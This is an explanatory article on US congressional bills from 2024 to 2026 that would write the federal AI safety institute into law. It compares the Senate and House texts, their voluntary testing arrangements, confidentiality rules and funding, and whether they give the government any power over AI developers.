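# US bills to write the federal AI safety institute into law as an evaluator of frontier models

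## The federal AI institute and the powers a law could give it

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in late 2023 to test advanced AI models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and no law has established it under either name. Since 2024, members of both parties have proposed bills to change that. Some would write the institute into law largely unchanged. Others would make testing compulsory, or assign it to the Energy Department, the National Security Agency or government-licensed private auditors. Congress had passed none of the bills to make the institute permanent as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

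These bills differ in what the government could do about a company unwilling to cooperate. This is hard to see from their titles.

The institute's name has since changed again. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Commerce had originally placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. That placement explains much about what the institute could and could not do.

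### How AISI began

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023, Federal Register), a directive on AI to federal departments that did not need a vote in Congress. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on the powerful models they were training, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

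That same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate the most advanced models and support the department's work under the order. Neither section mentions such an institute.

The compulsory part of the order went to a different Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, explained the split in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a 31 July interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The bureau had the authority to demand reports but had not yet finished its rules, while AISI did testing, guidance and research. "We're not a regulatory organization," Kelly said, and she presented this as an advantage, saying that a research body can change course faster than a regulator.

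The institute was small, but it had strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the method of training language models on human feedback. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2024, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, while Kelly's interviewer put the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, at around $65 million a year. By the summer of 2024 it had assembled a consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil-society groups, and had published draft guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models. The guidance had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, none of them binding.

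Kelly and her interviewer thought such guidance could still influence developers through their customers. A bank's technology chief could read it, then ask Google or Microsoft whether they followed it before buying anything. That would put real pressure on developers, but it depends on customers caring about the same risks as the government. A bank has much more reason to ask whether a model will leak its data than whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

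### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Legislators need a measurable threshold, and several later bills use one from Biden's order. Until the Secretary of Commerce settled on better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

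Kelly said that most models on the market in July 2024 had used up to about 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the threshold. She also said that AISI would not limit itself to models above the threshold, because smaller, more efficient models were improving on scientific tests. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and it can also cover a harmless one that took a lot.

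The order also defined models by capability, describing ones that could, for example, evade human control, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or make it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical or biological weapons. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether it fits, whereas a developer can count operations before training starts.

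### The agreements of August 2024

AISI got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release. AISI would evaluate the models, work with the company on how to measure and reduce risks, and, together with UK AISI, suggest safety improvements to the company.

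The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model from AISI, no duty to act on AISI's suggestions and no AISI authority over release dates.

Voluntary access can still be very useful. Ordinary users get a model with its safeguards on, which refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. Developers frequently give government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's May 2026 announcement of further agreements. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

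The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The agreements now cover more companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing deals.

Kelly defended the voluntary approach by arguing that companies themselves want safe models, because a serious accident would set the whole industry back. That seems true on average. But the harm from such an accident would fall on everyone, while only one company gains from releasing its model a month early, and developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. Anyone worried by this will want a law that does more than preserve the agreements.

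### What a statute adds

NIST had no power to compel anyone. Federal law lists its basic powers, which NIST reproduces as 13 functions and 22 supporting activities. The agency may assist industry, compare standards, advise on technical problems, and cooperate with others on voluntary standards. The item closest to AI evaluation is developing methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems". The list does not let NIST demand a product for inspection or fine a company that refuses. NIST's archived *About Us* page describes it as "a non-regulatory Federal agency".

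An executive order cannot by itself give the institute compulsory powers. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, that federal agencies may perform only those functions for which they have some form of statutory authority. A president can, however, use compulsory powers that another statute already grants, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act.

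Codifying the institute means establishing it in a statute, since it so far exists only by executive decision. The clearest gain is permanence, because abolishing the institute would then take another statute. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had led to the institute's creation. His administration kept the institute but could have closed it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for codification on these grounds at a hearing in January 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him as calling it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency".

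A law can also give the institute duties and settle organizational matters such as who appoints its director and whom the director reports to. Without a law, the executive branch can change these arrangements informally. PBS News reported in November 2026 that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it. A statutory chain of command would give officials a law to cite in response to such requests, though it would not rule out all of them.

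An authorization permits a body, a task or a level of spending, while a separate law, called an appropriation, provides the funds. Congress can authorize a large sum and then appropriate a small one or nothing. Saturno notes that even a clause authorizing "not less than" some amount does not oblige Congress to provide it. An institute legally required to test models would still have that duty if it had no budget for testing. Congress can also fund a body that no statute has established, as it did when AISI received its $10 million.

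None of this gives the institute any power over companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. A law could make the institute permanent and fund it well without creating such an obligation. For example, the codification text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a study, with recommendations to Congress on "any additional authority the Center should have". Any new powers would require another bill.

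### Four powers

Power over a company can mean several things, and bills often grant one of them without the rest. Four are worth keeping apart.

1. Requiring a test. An official can make a developer hand over a model, or access to it, so that someone outside the company can examine it, and can penalize a refusal. Pre-deployment testing is outside testing of this sort before release. A duty to report the company's own results, like the one in Biden's order, falls short of it.
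2. Reviewing a safety framework. A safety framework, or "frontier AI framework" in some bills, is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. A reviewer judges whether the plan is good enough and, in the stronger versions, can send it back.
3. Judging compliance. Someone outside the company decides whether the developer has kept to its framework or to the law. This takes internal records, and probably conversations with staff, as well as access to the model.
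4. Stopping or delaying a release. An official can forbid a company to put a model on the market, or make it wait for a set period or until it meets a condition.

Suppose a developer has published a framework with a single promise. Before every release, its staff will check whether the model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the company will hold the model back until outside experts have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past its safeguards. This example can show what would change if a law gave a federal agency one power at a time.

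If the agency can only require a test, its scientists might run their own trials, find that the model does help an untrained person, and send the company that finding in writing. They would have no authority to rule that two weeks is too short or to find out whether the outside experts showed up.

An agency that can only review frameworks does not need access to the model. Its staff could read a framework a year before the model exists and object that the framework leaves out cyberattacks.

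Compliance concerns the company's conduct. If managers cut the promised two weeks to four days because a competitor was about to release, they broke the promise even if the model is harmless. The opposite case is more serious. A company whose framework covers only biology could follow it exactly and still release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and an honest auditor would have to report full compliance.

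In each of these cases, the company can release the model the next day. Only an official with the power to block a release can prevent that, and the official needs a test or audit done by someone else to know when to use that power.

In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have run its own tests just days before, and that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI could not stop a release itself, and the officials who could were mostly listening to others.

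Drafters sometimes deliberately separate the power to require an audit from the power to enforce its recommendations. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House discussion draft (text published for comment before formal introduction), would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### How a bill moves, and when it dies

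After a member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, it goes to a committee, where most bills stay. If the committee takes it up, members can amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. An approved bill waits on the chamber's calendar, the list of measures ready for debate, until the majority's leaders give it time on the floor. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president. Sponsors who run short of time may try to attach their text to a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. All of this must happen within a single Congress, which lasts two years and ends on 3 January of an odd-numbered year. Unfinished bills die on that day, even if a committee has approved them, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate's bill to codify AISI, cleared the Commerce Committee by voice vote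 in 2024 but died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, four senators introduced a new version on 26 February 2026. That version has to go through every step again before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

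## The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024: a voluntary institute

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024. AISI was then less than six months old and had not yet signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Three members of her committee joined her in sponsoring the bill: Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. In the committee's press release, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, the sponsors said the institute would "promote the development of voluntary standards". Lawyers at the firm Covington wrote on Inside Global Tech that the bill "focuses on innovation, not regulation".

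The committee rewrote the bill before approving it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), printed that December, shows the April text struck through, followed by the committee's replacement. Only about ten of the replacement's eighty or so pages concern the institute. The rest deal with public datasets for training AI, prize competitions, alliances with other countries on technical standards, and a study of federal rules that hold AI companies back. This breadth probably helped attract sponsors. In her statement, Blackburn praised Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is in her state, and the prospect of AI that detects fentanyl at the border, but did not mention safety.

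### Section 101: the institute

The reported version would add the institute to the NIST Act, the law that governs NIST. The agency's director would have 90 days to establish an AI Safety Institute within it. Section 101 does not mention the institute NIST already had, though the director could presumably have met the deadline by giving that office the new legal basis.

The institute's mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". It would have seven listed functions:

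- assess AI systems and develop best practices for building and using them reliably and securely
- support red-teaming and build test environments with allied countries
- publish tools and guidance for protecting the systems on which companies train models, including against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data
- set up "blue teams", which look for weaknesses on the defender's behalf and propose fixes
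- develop ways to detect and label synthetic images, audio and text
- catalogue the existing tests of AI systems and find out whether they work
- coordinate with similar institutes abroad

Checking the tests may be the most valuable item here, since a bad test can make a dangerous model look safe. A small research body can also do this work well without any power over companies.

The bill would give the director 180 days to set up a consortium of developers, users, evaluators, academics, federal laboratories and civil-society groups to support the institute, though AISI already had one. The director would have to consult the consortium at least every quarter and report to Congress each year on its members' contributions.

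Under the bill, AISI would base its assessments on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". It would therefore get access to an unreleased model only if the developer chose to provide it, as under the agreements AISI signed that August.

The bill would let companies that volunteer exempt any content they deem confidential from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which the public can request government records. That law already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but an agency decides what qualifies, and a requester can challenge the decision in court. Under S. 4178, only the company and AISI could see the exempted material, although NIST's director could release aggregated data with identifying details removed.

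This would probably have made developers more willing to share, but it could also have kept AISI's staff from reporting a danger. If a developer gave them internal documents, all marked confidential, showing that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, then on a plain reading the staff could not pass the documents to the Department of Homeland Security, because the clause has no exception for emergencies. It is less clear whether they could pass on the results of their own tests, because the clause covers what a company provides and does not mention what AISI works out from it.

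The bill would deny AISI's resources to any entity owned, controlled or influenced by a "covered nation", so some companies could not take part. Defence law uses that term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Money and staff

The reported text authorizes no money for the institute. Congress could still have funded it each year, as it had with the first $10 million, but AISI's supporters would have had no authorized amount to cite in budget negotiations.

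NIST already had a special power to appoint up to 15 critical technical experts and set their pay. Section 302 would raise the limit to 30 and extend the power through 2035. The 15 extra places would be for all of NIST, so AISI would have to compete for them with the agency's other laboratories.

Section 303 would let private money reach NIST indirectly by creating a Foundation for Standards and Metrology, a nonprofit that could raise donations and transfer funds to the agency. NIST's director could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. The section bars gifts from "foreign countries of concern" and their entities, but not from American AI developers. The foundation would have to publish its donors' names and place "appropriate limits" on their ability to decide how it spends their money.

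### Testing with the national laboratories

Section 102 comes closer to the testing that people worried about dangerous models have in mind. Within a year, NIST's director and the Secretary of Energy would jointly set up a programme of testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. They could use the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and staff who work on nuclear weapons. Such staff are useful because checking a model's answers about a weapon requires knowing the correct answers, and much of that knowledge is secret.

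The programme would have to prioritize security weaknesses in AI systems, using classified testbeds if necessary. The listed subjects include models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials would also have to consider how their tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequence data that could help someone create a pandemic. They would develop automated tests where practical, estimate how much computing power the tests need, and research ways to make them cheaper.

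The bill would give companies that sell foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them. Companies that build AI agents or robots on top of such models would get the same opportunity. The bill has no compute threshold like the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, and has little need for one, because it would not require model developers to do anything.

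The programme has weaknesses even as a voluntary one. In what looks like a drafting mistake, its confidentiality clause would let only the company and NIST see a company's confidential material, although the Energy Department would jointly run the programme and its laboratories might do much of the testing.

The measures of success are also strange for a security programme. After three years, officials would report to Congress on how well it had encouraged collaboration and how far it had increased the use of AI in government and business. A programme that found a serious danger and persuaded a company to delay a product could score badly on both measures.

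Section 104 would generally require NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for any computing or expertise it used, unless "the Secretary" (presumably of Commerce) waived the requirement. Under the same section, the bill's provisions on the institute and testbeds would not let Commerce spend the Energy Department's money. Because AISI had no authorized funding of its own, it might have had a legal right to work with the department's laboratories but no money to pay them. The programme would expire after seven years.

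### The four powers

S. 4178 contains none of the four powers over companies. AISI could not require a test. It could compare a developer's published safety framework with its own best practices, but no developer would have to write a framework, submit it, or answer criticism of it. AISI would have no compliance to judge, because the bill creates no duties for developers. No official could use the bill to delay a release.

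The bill's wording is meant to prevent anyone from reading such powers into it later. The title of the part covering both the institute and the testbeds begins with "voluntary". Section 101, which describes AISI's work, ends by saying that nothing there gives NIST's director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect on the day before" enactment, and NIST had no enforcement authority. The testbed section similarly says that nothing in it may "require a person to disclose any information".

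If a developer broke a promise in its published framework, AISI might never find out unless someone at the company reported it. Even then, AISI staff could only ask the company to reconsider.

After the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, the sponsors' announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, described an institute that would develop "rigorous testing for advanced AI models". AISI could have developed such tests, but it would have needed the developers' cooperation to run them on the most advanced models before release.

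### What changed in committee

The April version had been no tougher on companies, and its rule on enforcement authority was almost identical. It did describe a more active institute, with a director of its own. The main differences between the two texts in the U.S. Senate print are these:

| Subject | Introduced, April 2024 | Reported, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish AISI | One year | 90 days |
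| Leadership | A director, reporting to the head of NIST, with power to hire staff and sign contracts | No director specified |
| Gifts | AISI's director could accept them, except from foreign governments | A separate foundation could raise donations for NIST |
| Evaluations | AISI would "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations" | AISI would assess systems and support red-teaming |
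| Research on model safety | A listed function | Not listed |
| Harmful incidents | AISI would develop guidelines to help agencies track them | Not listed |
| Confidentiality | No exemption from public-records requests | Exemption for anything a company deems confidential |
| Voluntary tests of foundation models | AISI's director would run them with Energy, and officials could publish findings | NIST's head and Energy would run them, with no provision for public reports on the findings |
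| China | No specific bar on joining AI standards alliances | Barred until it meets its World Trade Organization commitments |

The April text specified who would lead AISI and whom that person would answer to. The reported text removed AISI's director. This matters because NIST's director would decide how AISI was run, and a later administration could change the arrangement without asking Congress.

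The bill's vocabulary also changed. The April version would have had AISI study "system and model safety" and develop practices for "safe development". In the reported version's list of functions, "safety" occurs only in the institute's name, and the practices are for "reliable and secure development".

The reported version introduces its list with the word "include", so AISI would still be free to do things the list omits. Its staff could have kept studying safety and running their own evaluations under a sympathetic NIST director, but nobody could have cited a statutory duty to continue that work if a director didn't support it.

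### The markup of 31 July 2024

The committee had planned to take up the bill in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). It took up the bill on 31 July at a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. Cantwell and Young offered a substitute for the whole text, and the committee considered amendments to the substitute. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, offered several. Two passed, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

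Cruz called one of these his "no woke AI" amendment. Section 304 of the reported bill matches its description. It would require the president, within seven days of enactment, to bar federal agencies from adopting any policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 ideas. Nine are general claims about race and sex, such as that one race is inherently superior. The other four concern AI, including the ideas that developers should design AI systems "in an equitable way" to prevent disparate impacts (worse outcomes for a protected group) and that they should assess such impacts before deployment. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* described the amendment as targeting "lots of AI ethics provisions".

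AISI could not require anything, so a ban on requiring bias assessments would have meant little to it. But the ban also covered recommending them, which would have limited AISI's voluntary guidance, its main way of influencing companies. Arguably, AISI could not have advised hospitals to check whether a diagnostic model made more mistakes on women than on men before using it. The April text, by contrast, had included bias among the things the foundation model tests would measure.

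Cruz's other successful amendment concerned outsiders working for agencies. He had earlier investigated links between Biden administration staff and technology companies. Under section 305 of the reported bill, fellows, contractors and consultants could work for an agency under the act only if they and the head of the agency first certified that they would not perform "inherently governmental" functions. The agency's inspector general would audit the arrangements every year, including who was paying the fellows. These rules are milder than the amendment Nextgov described, which would prohibit consultants with ties to Big Tech from working on AI policy. They seem a reasonable precaution for an institute that would handle competing companies' secrets, though they would add some paperwork for a small office that needs outside experts.

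The committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, to reject Cruz's proposal to rescind Biden's executive order, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cantwell objected that the order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". This was not quite right, since both printed versions of S. 4178 cite the order by number in a clause about public datasets. But neither includes the order's compulsory reporting rules.

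Another defeated amendment would have required the government to get congressional approval before entering into technology agreements with foreign governments. Cruz feared that officials would use these agreements to bring in European rules without going through Congress. Cantwell agreed that Congress should hear more about the agreements but wanted to keep the flexibility to make them. AISI was meant to work with UK AISI and other foreign counterparts, and waiting for Congress could have delayed any formal agreement by months or years.

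Nextgov also reported that Cruz tried and failed to remove a requirement for AI developers to carry out environmental impact assessments. Neither printed version contains such a requirement. The closest provision is a list of possible topics for prize competitions, which mentions the environmental impact of manufacturing.

### Supporters and opponents

Two days before the markup, more than 45 technology companies, trade and research organizations and safety advocates sent the committee's leaders a letter supporting the bill. At the markup, a senator entered into the record a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and more than 40 companies and organizations, according to an automatic transcript on Dailymotion. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that endorsed the bill that week.

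The letter's main argument was about international competition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes the signatories' warning that without a body like AISI "the US risks ceding leadership to other countries" that were developing their own AI measurements and standards. The senator at the markup made a similar point and listed the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union as having set up comparable institutes. The signatories also repeated AISI's reasoning that safety creates trust, trust makes people willing to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation.

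This argument has some merit, because American companies would rather have American officials than foreign ones work out how to test AI products. But like Kelly's hope that customers would press developers to follow AISI's guidance, it works best for risks that customers care about. The endorsements show that the bill was acceptable to the industry, which is unsurprising because it imposed no requirements on companies and offered to keep their secrets confidential.

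Cruz was the bill's main critic. He wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", and warned that China would be happy to see Congress handicap American companies. He also argued that S. 4178 and several other bills before the committee would expand Biden's order. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". He objected that Biden had assigned NIST to guide agencies and industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI".

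"Radical" is hard to defend as a description of the bill's text. Cruz had a better case about what might happen later, because voluntary standards can become binding if another agency writes them into a regulation or a contract, and the bill would not have prevented that. He was also right that writing the institute into law would protect part of Biden's AI policy from a future president, which was a good reason for a senator who opposed that policy to vote against the bill.

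### No floor vote

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). A voice vote does not record how each member voted, so the extent of the opposition is unknown.

Senators had little time left before the November elections. The DLA Piper lawyers thought some of the provisions approved that day might end up in the annual defence bill. Their colleague Tony Samp told Axios (*Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills*, 2024) that compromise on AI had always been most likely in November and December. The sponsors tried for a year-end deal, which also had to account for a separate House bill.

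Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December 2024, four and a half months after the committee's vote. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists nine sponsors by then: four Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema. The Democrats included Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who had more control than anyone else over which bills reached the floor. The committee filed no written report, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar as number 725 with sixteen days left in the 118th Congress, and the Senate never voted on it.

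## The House bill of 2024 and the failed year-end push

On 9 September 2024, six weeks after the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), a much shorter bill on the same institute. The House Science Committee approved it two days later. His first co-sponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat; Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's Republican chairman; and Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat. Obernolte and Lieu led an AI task force that the House leaders of both parties had set up in February.

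A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans called the bill more "stripped down" than the Senate's, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*. The House bill would create a center and a supporting consortium. The Republicans left out the Senate bill's testbeds, prize competition and international alliances because they considered these already part of NIST's core work.

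### The Center for AI Advancement and Reliability

As introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (US Congress, 2024) would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who runs NIST, to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The requirement would apply only if Congress provided money, and it would have no deadline. The Under Secretary could lead the Center or choose someone else to lead it.

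Obernolte did not explain the new name when he presented the bill to the committee. In the transcript published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), Lofgren says she is disappointed that the bill renames AISI. She expected the mission to stay the same but thought the new name "could create new confusion domestically and internationally". The most likely reason for the change is that many Republicans associated AISI with President Biden. Senator Todd Young, the Senate bill's main Republican sponsor, offered that December to rename his own bill if it would help, so he at least thought the name was losing votes.

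The House bill left "safety" out of the Center's name but used the word throughout its text. The Center's first purpose would be to advance the science of measuring AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The Senate committee had kept "safety" in the institute's name but dropped it from the list of functions.

The Center's listed activities include testing what AI systems can and cannot do, developing better tests, advising federal agencies on risk and working with allied countries. All of them seem to be optional, though the sentence introducing the list is garbled ("The activities of the Center, which the Center may include the following"). Under a separate list of mandatory tasks, the Under Secretary would have to support research into AI risks, assess scenarios in which AI could threaten economic or national security, and avoid duplicating the work of NIST's laboratories.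 A director who didn't want to test models could probably satisfy these requirements with research projects and desk studies.

The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and nothing for later years. The whole section, including the Center, would have expired six years after enactment, so the House bill offered much less permanence than the Senate's.

### Limits on regulators

H.R. 9497 grants none of the four powers over companies. The Center could not require a test, because the bill bars any reading that would force a company to share data. Developers would not have to write a safety framework or submit one for review. The bill creates no duties for developers, so there would be no compliance to judge, and it gives no official the power to delay a release. It also bars any reading that would give regulatory authority to any federal, state, tribal or local agency.

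The bill also restricts powers that other agencies might already have. If a company gave NIST information for the Center's work, no agency at any level of government could use that information "to regulate the activity of such entity".

The developer described earlier promised two weeks of outside testing before each release, and a state might require companies to keep such promises. If the developer had shared records with the Center showing that managers stopped the testing after four days, the state could not use those records against it. The state would need to learn the same facts some other way, and even then the developer might argue that the evidence had come from the Center.

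The case for the rule is reasonable. A voluntary institute depends on companies being candid, and their lawyers will advise against candour if a regulator can read the results. But the rule most benefits companies with something to hide, and it has no exception for emergencies.

The rule would cover information that a company shares or provides, but it is unclear from the bill whether that includes the results of tests the Center runs on a model the company has lent it. If it does, Anthropic could have used such a rule in 2026 to challenge the Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable, if officials had relied on tests that CAISI ran with access Anthropic volunteered.

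### The committee's argument about money

At the markup on 11 September, Lucas said none of the day's nine AI bills would "impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Obernolte stressed that the Center's standards would be voluntary. Lofgren argued that the science behind AI safety was "in its infancy" and that good governance would need better measurements first.

The committee adopted two amendments without opposition. Sean Casten of Illinois added labour organizations to the groups that would work with the Center, and Haley Stevens of Michigan added privacy and confidentiality to its areas of focus.

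Stevens, a Democrat, also offered an amendment to remove the $10 million authorization. According to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), she did not propose another figure and meant the amendment to start a discussion about funding. She pointed out that the United Kingdom had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Lofgren agreed that the bill "significantly underfunds" the work.

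Lucas answered that $10 million matched what Congress had given AISI for fiscal 2024 and was twice what NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. These claims are hard to reconcile unless NIST had not yet spent much of AISI's money or Lucas was leaving that money out of the total. He also described the authorization as $10 million per year, though the introduced text covers one year. He said removing the figure would be "a blank check", which overstates the danger, because Congress would still have had to appropriate any money. Stevens withdrew the amendment, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote.

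The bill's supporters had different aims. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Scale AI, and from the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two advocacy groups that wanted stronger safeguards.

### How the two bills differed

On 14 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024), a clause-by-clause comparison of H.R. 9497 and the Senate committee's version of S. 4178. It lists the bills' provisions and the two analysts' opinions in separate columns. In the table here, the middle columns give the provisions and the last gives the opinions.

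| Subject | House bill | Senate bill | Tsalidis and Klein's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the body | The Under Secretary who runs NIST, with no deadline | "The Director", within 90 days | The deadline is better, but "Director" needs a definition |
| Who leads it | The Under Secretary or a designee | Not specified | The Senate's silence could hinder decisions in the first year |
| Mission | Measurement science, voluntary practices and public understanding, with safety named throughout | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI | The House mission is broader and more focused on safety |
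| Testbeds | None | A programme run jointly with the Energy Department | Important, though voluntary participation may limit it |
| Consortium | Would look for gaps in the Center's work, with one report within two years | Quarterly consultation and annual reports | The House gives it better functions, the Senate better reporting |
| Funding | $10 million for one year | No amount | $10 million is too little |
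| Companies' data | Agencies could not use it to regulate the company that supplied it | Confidential material exempt from public-records requests, with access limited to the company and the institute | The House rule is "highly risky"; the Senate's needs a national security exception |
| Expiry | The Center ends after six years | The testbeds end after seven; the institute has no end date | The House limit is more restrictive |

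The most important difference is that the Senate rule limits who may see a company's secrets, while the House rule limits what officials may do with them. The House bill would not have stopped the Center's staff from sending the nerve-agent files in the earlier example to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could have used them to prepare for an attack, but not to regulate the developer.

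Tsalidis and Klein's objection to the House rule is strong. They worried that a government might find an urgent danger and be unable to act on it. Their concern about the word "Director" seems minor by comparison, because the Senate provision would go into NIST's governing law, where it is hard to see whom the word could mean other than NIST's director.

They also thought both bills described testing too indirectly, and wanted the institute to be able to test models itself. This is a fair criticism of the Senate text. The House text does mention "conducting evaluations", but it lets the Center choose not to do any.

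Two of their entries on the House bill do not match the introduced text. One includes red-teaming in the Center's evaluations, but the bill mentions it only as a subject for research on testing methods. The other treats 15 as a limit on the Center's staff and compares it with 30 in the Senate bill. Both numbers refer to NIST's special hiring power, which H.R. 9497 would simply extend from 2027 to 2029, according to the summary of a Congressional Budget Office estimate in LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Under either bill, NIST could have hired more people for the Center through the normal process.

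None of these differences seemed likely at the time to stop a bill from passing. The House committee's Democratic staff told FedScoop that there was "nothing we can't address in conference", where the two chambers negotiate a common text.

### The search for a vehicle

Congress had little time for such negotiations. In September, the DLA Piper lawyers had said that some of the AI provisions might be added to the annual defence bill or a year-end spending package. Congress would take up both in the lame-duck session, the weeks after the November election when the outgoing Congress still sits.

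In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies and organizations asked Congress in a letter to codify the institute's work before the end of the year, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. They argued that this would preserve American influence over technical standards. On 21 November, SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) urged the four party leaders to take "swift and decisive action" on responsible AI in the time remaining. The advocacy group Encode called for a package covering safety as well as innovation.

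The best evidence that party leaders were negotiating is a Senate floor speech on 10 December, in which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that their committees should work together to finish AI legislation that year (Congressional Record, 2024). The evidence on how the talks were going is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. One told Axios (2024) around election day that the talks were going well. A week later, a House Republican leadership aide told Axios (2024) that the chambers were still negotiating over which AI measures to put in the defence bill.

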